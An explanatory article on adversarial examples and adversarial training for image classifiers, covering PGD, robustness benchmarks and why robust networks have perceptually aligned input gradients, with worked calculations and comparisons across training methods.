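# Perceptually aligned gradients and the representations of adversarially robust models

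## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and input gradients

An image classifier, nearly always a neural network today, assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Someone who knows the network can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. The changed picture is called an *adversarial example*. The main remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples, which makes it harder to fool. A network trained this way is a *robust classifier*, and one trained without them is a *standard classifier*. The training also has side effects with little obvious connection to security. One is that the small pixel changes that would most affect a robust classifier's answer often look like the object in the picture, while those for a standard classifier mostly look like noise. Gradients that resemble the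 object in this way are called *perceptually aligned gradients*.

### Images, logits and gradients

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. With every number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space. Images from ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, are usually given to the network at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Almost every point in pixel space looks like television static, and photographs take up a tiny part of the space.

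The network passes the image through a series of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. The vector of activations that a chosen layer assigns to an image is that layer's *representation* of the image. The last layer produces one number per class, the *logits*, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

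During training, a loss function measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower it. The *input gradient* is the derivative of an output with respect to every pixel value, with the weights held fixed. It has one number for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image.

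People use input gradients both to explain a network's answers and to attack the network. If the "cat" logit responds strongly to the pixels around the ears and hardly at all to those of the sofa, that is some evidence about what the network relies on. The evidence is limited because a gradient describes very small changes around one image and can miss what a large change would do. For an attack, the gradient of the loss gives the direction in pixel space in which the network's answer gets worse fastest, and the attacker changes the image in that direction.

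### How small changes add up

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change δ to an input x, chosen to alter the model's output as much as possible. A *threat model* defines "small" by fixing the set of changes the attacker may make. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual version, in which the attack succeeds if the network's top class for x + δ is wrong and the size of δ in some norm is at most ε.

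Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single color value. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can shift every value in the image by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and its usual limit is 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker could change one color value by half its range or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. Each threat model allows some perturbations that the other forbids, and both leave out many changes that wouldn't mislead a person, such as a slight rotation.

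Why should 8 levels out of 255 matter? A linear model gives much of the answer. Take f(x) = w·x + b with 3,072 inputs, where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and let a positive f mean "cat" and a negative f mean "dog". The input gradient of f is just w. An attacker who wants to lower f subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Each input then contributes only 0.01 × 8/255, but all the contributions have the same sign, so together they move the output by

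3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now suppose the attacker flips a coin for every input instead. The perturbation has exactly the same ℓ∞ size, but most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017,

which is about 55 times smaller. Say f was 0.9, which corresponds to a 71% probability of "cat". The coin-flip perturbation leaves it at 71%. The worst-case one takes it down to 48%, and the label changes to "dog".

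*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that an attacker who changes each of a linear model's n inputs by ε can move its output by ε·m·n, where m is the average weight size. This shift grows in proportion to n, whereas the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n. The paper tested the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change to each pixel, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily. The optimal perturbation had no connection to 3s and 7s that people could see.

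Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same trick to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* takes one step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

On handwritten digits, this made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Linearity is only one explanation for adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues list several competing ones, including reliance on features that predict the label well but stop doing so after tiny changes to the image.

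### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

One step is exact for a linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a network the gradient changes as the image moves, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and looks again after each one. This is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. (The attacker actually climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word.) Under the ℓ∞ threat model it goes like this:

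1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current image.
3. Move every color value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back into the permitted set: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the allowed range, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1.
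5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

Suppose a color value starts at level 100, α is 2 levels and ε is 8. If the gradient for that value stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. For ℓ2, step 3 moves the whole image a distance α along the gradient, and step 4 shrinks the total perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

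*Adversarial training* puts this attack inside the training loop. Its standard form comes from Aleksander Madry's group at MIT, in 2017, and is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the training images. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most for a given image and weights. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep that loss low. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their original labels. For the next batch, the attack starts afresh against the new weights.

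For the linear model, the inner maximum has a formula, so there is no need to run an attack. The worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (In the example above, that sum is 30.72, which again gives 0.96.) Adversarial training therefore penalizes the absolute size of every weight, and a weight on an input that barely helps predict the label raises the loss more than it lowers it. Since a linear model's weights are also its input gradient, this penalty applies directly to the gradient.

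Random noise is no substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained with their one-step attack, the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, the error rate was 86.2% for noise of ±ε and 90.4% for noise drawn uniformly between those limits. This is expected from the coin-flip calculation, because most random perturbations barely change the output and so give the network very little to learn from.

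Adversarial training with PGD takes more computation than ordinary training because every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one.

### Measuring robustness

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally it would count the images for which no successful perturbation exists anywhere within ε, but nobody can search the whole set. A test can only report that certain attacks failed, and so, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, the measured figure is an upper bound: a better attack may bring it down. (A few methods do give mathematical guarantees, among them randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image.)

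An attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. Under *gradient masking*, the model's gradients don't lead an attack such as PGD to those examples, so the model looks more robust than it is. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists the familiar causes: operations that have no useful derivative, randomness inside the model, and gradients that vanish or explode. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that models with an added component kept about 80–90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack, even though they were fully breakable. These models had none of the usual warning signs, since the added component was differentiable throughout.

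The common test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings so that researchers cannot tune the attack, even by accident, to make their own defense look stronger. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from differences between logits, which still gives a usable gradient when the network is very confident. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so it serves as a check for gradient masking. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

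Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% when evaluators adapted the attack to MeanSparse, an operation the model's designers had added after training. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators also tested it on adversarial images made on a different network.

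The best CIFAR-10 figure that has held up is 73.71%, from a large convolutional network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that work first on the leaderboard. For ImageNet, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a top RobustBench result of 62.12%. That is another MeanSparse model scored by AutoAttack alone, so the figure may be slightly too high. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, and it omits a higher result from the same year. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion web images, first at low resolution with weak attacks to save compute, then in a short, harder stage. That appears to be the highest published figure as of late 2026.

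| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 94.78% | 0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, the Madry group's model | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, best robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, top of RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, billion-parameter model | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

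Robust models are usually somewhat less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench with standard networks of the same architecture and found that the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Even the best robust CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images after changes that do not fool people.

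All of these numbers concern labels, as does the training objective, which rewards predicting the correct class on every image within ε of a training image. This limits how far a small change can move the output. The objective doesn't require the gradient to resemble anything, or the network's internal layers to represent images in a way people would find sensible, but adversarial training changed both. Goodfellow and colleagues briefly noted in 2014 that the weights of their adversarially trained network had become "significantly more localized and interpretable". Tsipras and colleagues later observed that the input gradients of robust classifiers line up with the visible features of the objects in the images. It was not obvious why training a network to resist attacks would have these effects.

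## What it means for an input gradient to match human perception

The observation behind most later work was a side result. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set out to show that robust training can cost a classifier some accuracy on unaltered images. They also plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise. Those of the robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The only processing was to clip extreme values and rescale the rest for display, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate visualization techniques to get anything recognizable out of a standard network. (Ross and Doshi-Velez had reported something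 similar for digits and written characters, using a penalty on the gradient instead of adversarial training.)

Tsipras and colleagues expected robust networks to share some features of human perception because people's judgments don't change under small adversarial perturbations. A network that learns to ignore these perturbations gains an invariance that people already have. That makes some convergence with human vision plausible, but a network could ignore small perturbations in many ways, and this doesn't explain why its gradients should show ears or wheels. They called their experiments "only exploratory", and their evidence was that the pictures looked right. Two years later, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims of human alignment still rested mostly on visualizations, without an in-depth study of robust models using human subjects.

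### Three uses of the term

Kaur and colleagues coined the phrase "perceptually aligned gradients" in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019). They meant that repeatedly changing an image in the direction that raises a classifier's score for a chosen class produces a picture that resembles that class. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, use the phrase slightly differently, for the original observation by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradient itself aligns with human perception. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separate these two uses and add a third phenomenon, the sharpness of SmoothGrad maps.

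SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) cleans up a gradient for display by averaging the gradients computed on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. They got the clearest maps with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

These phenomena can occur separately. Gradient ascent adds up many gradients, most of them computed at images that no longer look much like the original, so even if a network's gradient outlines the dog in a photograph, gradient ascent on that network may fail to turn a cat into a dog. SmoothGrad changes the gradient map without changing the network, by averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image. This average is the gradient of the network's average output over those copies. Apart from sampling error, a SmoothGrad map of a standard network is therefore the plain gradient of a smoothed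 network, much like the ones randomized smoothing uses to guarantee robustness.

The basic sense of the term concerns the single gradient. Even here, "matches human perception" could mean that the gradient resembles the image, that it marks the pixels carrying the label, or that it marks the features people use. Researchers have tested each of these separately. (Srinivas and colleagues use yet another measure, similarity to the score that a diffusion model learns.)

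### Distance from the boundary and resemblance to the image

A saliency map is a picture meant to show which pixels mattered to a classification, and the input gradient is the simplest kind. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier with two classes. It classifies an image x by the sign of ⟨x, z⟩, the sum of the pixel values weighted by z. Its decision boundary is the set of images for which this sum is zero. This set includes the all-zero image, so the boundary passes through the origin.

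How far is a given image x from that boundary? The quickest way to change the sum is to move straight along the weight vector z, and a step of length t in that direction changes the sum by t‖z‖. To bring the sum to zero, the step must have length

ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and z. Since z is also the classifier's input gradient, the distance to the boundary equals the image's norm times the absolute cosine between image and gradient. For an image with norm 10, a cosine of 0.02 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.2 puts it at 2. Larger weights make no difference, because ‖z‖ cancels out. The only way to move the boundary away from this image is to make the gradient more like it, or more like its negative. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value,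 so a gradient with a cosine of 0.02 resembles the image no more than static does.

Etmann and colleagues call ‖x‖ · |cos θ| the *alignment*. It doesn't match the distance when the classifier adds a constant b to the sum ⟨x, z⟩, because the distance becomes |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖. If b has the same sign as the sum and |b|/‖z‖ is 1.8, the image with a cosine of 0.02 is at distance 2 even though its gradient looks like static.

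Deep networks have many such constants, called biases. A network with the common ReLU activation, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, is linear within a small region around each image. Etmann and colleagues proved that each of its logits is exactly ⟨x, gradient⟩ plus a contribution from the biases. Without biases, the distance estimated from this linear approximation would again equal an alignment, but with the gradient of the difference between the winning logit and its closest rival. People usually plot the gradient of the winning logit alone. The link between robustness and the visible map is therefore weak when the biases matter a lot or when these two gradients point in different directions.

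To test how closely alignment tracks robustness, Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The penalty also makes a network more robust. Median alignment rose with median robustness across the models. Within a single ImageNet model, however, there was no visible correlation between an image's distance from the decision boundary and the alignment of its gradient. On handwritten digits, distance and alignment were highly correlated image by image, though median alignment leveled off in the most robust models. So the formula predicts the trend across ImageNet models but is little help in predicting alignment for a single photograph. Part of the trend may also come from the penalty making the networks more nearly linear. In the bound that Etmann and colleagues derived for ImageNet,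 the share due to alignment rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the models became more robust.

Alignment is also a rough proxy for what people see. A black pixel has the value zero and adds nothing to ⟨x, gradient⟩, so highlighting the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 doesn't increase a gradient's alignment. Because alignment uses the absolute value of this product, a gradient that resembles a photographic negative also counts as aligned. On ImageNet, the signed product had a median of about zero, so negative values were about as common as positive ones.

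### Whether the largest gradients mark the pixels that matter

A gradient could resemble the whole picture, background included, and still be useless as an explanation. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most uses of gradient maps, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, works as follows:

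1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

The retraining is needed because the original network has never seen mostly blank images, and it might make errors on them only because they are unfamiliar. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients predict the label better than those with the largest.

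Standard ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was under 40%. A simpler standard network did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing for most values of k, although one trained on photographed house numbers scored above zero. Robust networks scored above zero on all four datasets, and training with a larger ε raised their scores further. On the house numbers, robust networks beat standard ones by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points when 10% of the pixels were kept.

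Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR is limited because nobody knows which features a network trained on real photographs uses. A new network might find information in pixels that the old one ignored. They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant features are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

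Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradients were also highlighting where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the standard gradients highlighted only the digit. They then simplified the problem so that each input was ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the rest are zero. Standard networks had equally large gradients at all five positions where the nonzero number could appear, and a theorem for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer describes a classifier with the same property.

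A classifier that adds up the first five numbers gets every label right, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, wherever the signal is. But it isn't robust, because an attacker who can shift each number by 0.35 can turn a total of 1 into −0.75. Suppose the classifier instead ignores any value of up to 0.35 and adds up only the excess. Under the same attack, the signal drops to 0.65 and contributes 0.30, the other four positions contribute nothing, and the answer stays correct. This classifier's gradient is zero at the empty positions. Networks that Shah and colleagues trained adversarially at 0.35 also had gradients that picked out only the signal. They left open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in real images.

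### Comparison with the features people use

None of these tests involves data from people. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used maps from ClickMe, a game in which players mark the parts of an image that help identify the object. The maps concentrate on features such as the faces of animals and the wheels and fronts of cars. For 283 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers looked for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's answer. They recorded the perturbation's size and its rank correlation with the human map of the same photograph. A high correlation means that the attack changes the parts of the image people use to identify the object.

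More accurate networks needed larger perturbations (correlation 0.70), but the perturbations matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The most accurate network, at 89.57% on ImageNet, had a correlation of −0.15 with the human maps, so its attacks tended to avoid the features people use. A smaller network with 78.98% accuracy had a correlation of 0.38. Pixel-level noise does not seem to be the cause, because *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the related trade-off between accuracy and human-like importance maps persists after shrinking the maps 16-fold, which would blur away such noise.

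Adversarially trained ResNets were a partial exception, since they withstood large perturbations and agreed moderately with the human maps. But attacks on them changed the background at least as much as the object. The networks that agreed best with the human maps were those Linsley and colleagues had trained with the *neural harmonizer*, a loss term that pulls a network's gradients toward the ClickMe maps. Fooling a harmonized ResNet-50 took perturbations with an average size of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was about 14% more accurate.

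The perturbation sizes may be overestimated because the attack took only three gradient steps. A weak attack can miss smaller perturbations that would have worked, especially on a network with gradient masking. A stronger attack gave a similar pattern, but only in a very small test. The human maps are also limited because they record only where the useful features are. A shapeless blob over a monkey's face would score well, although nobody could recognize a monkey in it.

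### Readable, faithful and human-like gradients

A map is *readable* if people can recognize the object in it, *faithful* if it correctly describes what the network's output depends on, and *human-like* if it marks the features people rely on. The blob is human-like in its location but not readable. People can easily take a map's readability as evidence that it is also faithful and human-like.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that a saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was nothing real to learn about the classes. A map that explains a network's decisions should change a great deal in both tests. Plain gradients did.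 Maps from Guided Backprop, a method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random, and still outlined the bird in a photograph. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

The criticism of Guided Backprop may be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the data, and that Guided Backprop passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient. It is still true that a clear picture of the object can come from the image itself.

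This matters less for Tsipras and colleagues' comparison because they used the plain gradient for both kinds of network. The difference between noise and recognizable edges must therefore come from the training. Still, edges alone are weak evidence of what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that even a single convolutional layer with a random filter has gradients that trace edges, because the set of active ReLUs changes at edges.

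A gradient map can also be accurate but unreadable. The gradient of the 3,072-input linear classifier with weights of ±0.01 looks like static, yet it describes the classifier completely apart from one constant. Smilkov and colleagues raised the same possibility for deep networks, where scattered pixels that look random to people might be central to the decision. They thought it more likely that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. When they moved an image along a path too short for anyone to see a difference, the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply. Under both explanations, the gradient can be exactly right about an infinitesimal change, but under the second it is a poor guide to larger changes.

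Robust networks do not remove this problem entirely. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found that adversarial training concentrated CIFAR-10 gradients on fewer pixels, raising a sparsity index from 0.49 to 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 1. Adding random noise to the image also changed the maps less. But the maps became slightly less stable relative to the network's output, and could change even when the logits barely moved. Blurring the network's internal activations during adversarial training recovered some of that stability, and 65 participants judged the resulting maps more sufficient and trustworthy. Such ratings measure how convincing people find a map, and a sharp outline from Guided Backprop might well have convinced the participants too.

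## Which training methods and perturbation types give readable gradients

Most of the robust networks described so far came from adversarial training, which trains a network entirely on images altered along its own gradients. Their readable gradients could result from that procedure or from robustness itself, however a network acquires it. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by examining robust classifiers that were never trained on adversarial examples.

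### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes a robust classifier out of an ordinary network f, the base network, by averaging its output over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Every color value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Two images that are close together have nearly the same cloud of noisy copies, so their averaged probabilities must be similar even if f is erratic. This leads to a guarantee. If p₁ and p₂ are the averaged probabilities of the two top classes, the answer stays the same under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

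(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the guaranteed radius is 0.73. The noise itself is far longer, about 194 for a 224 by 224 image. Raising σ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate. The base network usually trains on noisy images, since it has to classify them later, and this training needs no attack.

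Nobody can compute the average exactly, so its gradient has to be estimated. Kaur and colleagues drew N = 20 noise samples, computed the gradient of the target class's logit at each noisy copy, and took the mean:

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ z_t(x + ηᵢ)

The gradient of the logit is averaged over noisy copies of the input, as in SmoothGrad, which gives an unbiased estimate. With cross-entropy, the obvious estimate is biased because the logarithm is outside the average. Using the logit also produced better images.

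Their smoothed classifier was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with noise level σ = 0.5. They started from a photograph, picked a target class, and ran 300 steps of PGD to raise that class's score while staying within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the photograph. That distance is enough to shift every color value by about 26 levels out of 255, so the changes are easy to see. With a standard network, the result looked like a noisier version of the photograph. With the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one, features of the target class appeared. At σ = 1, the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered pieces of the object around the picture.

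Adding adversarial training to the smoothed classifier made little visible difference, although it is known to give much better guaranteed accuracy. The evidence is all example pictures, and it concerns gradient ascent more than the single gradient. Still, the pictures differ enough to show that a network can have readable gradients without adversarial examples in training.

### Readable gradients with little robustness

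Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The gradients were readable even at small budgets, where the networks were not very robust and lost only a little accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022), which extends the original observation to networks that label every pixel, describes such weak training as giving "little to no" robustness.

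These gradients were also useful for finding objects. In weakly supervised localization, a network trains on class labels alone, and researchers then use it to draw a box around the object. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) converts the gradient map to grayscale, rescales it, averages each pixel over a 3 by 3 window, and fits a box to the result. It tests this method on 5,794 bird photographs with known boxes from the CUB dataset. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adversarial training with a small ε improved localization on CUB. However, comparing boxes tests only where the gradient is large, as does the comparison with the ClickMe maps.

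Readable gradients therefore don't require high robustness. They may still require some, because a network that fails against perturbations of 8/255 may withstand 1/255 much better than a standard one. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with a small ℓ∞ budget were about as accurate as standard ones, but their gradients were already much smaller in total and concentrated on fewer pixels. So even weak adversarial training makes a network noticeably less sensitive to small changes in its input.

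### Gradient penalties and noise

A more direct way to reduce sensitivity is to penalize the size of the gradient during training. Over short distances the loss is roughly linear, so the formula for the linear model carries over approximately:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Adding the last term to the loss gives an approximation of adversarial training that uses only unaltered images.

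*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) trained a Swin-B, a vision transformer, this way on ImageNet. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.58%, against 56.12% for an adversarially trained Swin-B, and each training batch took 63% as long. The paper also measured the correlation, on a logarithmic scale, between the gradient's size at each pixel and the strength of the image's edges there, for 10,000 photographs. The average was +0.56 for both robust networks, whose gradients were larger at edges, and −0.45 for the standard network, whose gradients were larger in flat regions.

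This is better evidence than a few pictures, and the near-identical figures suggest that adversarial examples add nothing to this kind of alignment. But the measure counts edges in the background as much as those of the object, so it doesn't show whether the gradient highlights the object itself. The adversarially trained network also had many more gradient values very close to zero than the other robust network, almost all of them in the green channel. The researchers suspected a link with the special role of green in how cameras record images, but couldn't test this without raw camera files.

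Training on noisy images, without averaging the output afterwards, also gives readable gradients. Srinivas and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks using noise, a gradient penalty, ℓ2 adversarial training, or a penalty on how much the output changes when noise is added. They compared the gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the score, the direction in pixel space in which images become more probable. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how another neural network responds to the two pictures. As they strengthened each kind of training, similarity to the score rose until an intermediate level of robustness and then fell.

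Goodfellow and colleagues got almost no robustness from training with noise, probably because they limited the noise to the same maximum size as their adversarial perturbations. Noise on a CIFAR-10 image has to be about 55 times larger than an adversarial perturbation to move a linear classifier's output as far, according to the coin-flip calculation.

### 1-Lipschitz networks and optimal transport

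The methods above encourage a network to have small gradients, while a *1-Lipschitz* network has a hard limit built in. Its output can never change by more than the distance the image moves, or |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) builds such networks from linear layers that never stretch a vector and an activation function that sorts pairs of values instead of cutting off negative ones. With two classes, the sign of f(x) gives the label. If f(x) is 0.8, an attacker has to move the image an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.8 to bring the output to zero, so the label is guaranteed not to change within a radius of |f(x)|.

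They combined this limit with a loss taken from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For positive class μ and negative class ν, the loss is

E_ν[f(x)] − E_μ[f(x)] + λ E[ max(0, m − y f(x)) ]

The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows. The last term penalizes images that are misclassified or whose scores are within a margin m of zero. The label y is +1 or −1.

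Minimizing this loss is equivalent to solving a transport problem whose solution pairs images of one class with images of the other. Serrurier and colleagues proved that, for the best possible f, the gradient at x points along the line to the image paired with x. If there is a gap between the classes and m is small enough, the point x − f(x)∇f(x) lies on the decision boundary and is the closest adversarial example to x. An attacker following this gradient would move x toward a real image of the other class, so there is good reason to expect the gradient to be readable.

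The proof applies to an ideal solution, which trained networks only approximate. On faces and clothing, following the gradient produced the intended changes, such as opening a mouth. On ImageNet, the changes were less clear, possibly because a transport plan is hard to define for every pair of its 1,000 classes.

Other measurements on ImageNet were more favorable. μFidelity correlates the total importance a map gives to a set of pixels with the drop in the class score when random noise replaces them. It was 0.240 for the Lipschitz ResNet-50's plain gradients and 0.004 for the standard network's. The Lipschitz gradients also matched the human ClickMe maps better than those of any other network in the comparison, which included over 100 recent networks and a ResNet-50 trained with the neural harmonizer. However, the Lipschitz network's accuracy was 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters,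 compared with 75% for the standard ResNet-50, and training took three to six times as long. The Lipschitz and standard networks differed in their layers, activation function and loss, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from optimal transport.

### The norm and size of the perturbation

Training against ℓ∞ attacks should favor gradients concentrated on a few pixels, while training against ℓ2 attacks should not. For a linear classifier with gradient w, the worst perturbation of size ε changes the output by ε‖w‖₁ under the ℓ∞ norm and by ε‖w‖₂ under the ℓ2 norm. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so an ℓ2 attacker can change both classifiers' outputs equally. Their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.42, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change the second classifier's output 42% more.

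Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, using a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow, and ε and the penalty on large weights shrink at suitable rates, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers possible, one that minimizes a combination of average gradient norm and complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient norm is the ℓ1 norm.

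In two deeper networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Hoyer sparsity of the gradients rose with ε under ℓ∞ training but not under ℓ2 training. Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all values have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. Because it ignores the gradient's overall size, it is more informative than the other measure used, the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold. That share rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks, even if the relative sizes of its values stay the same.

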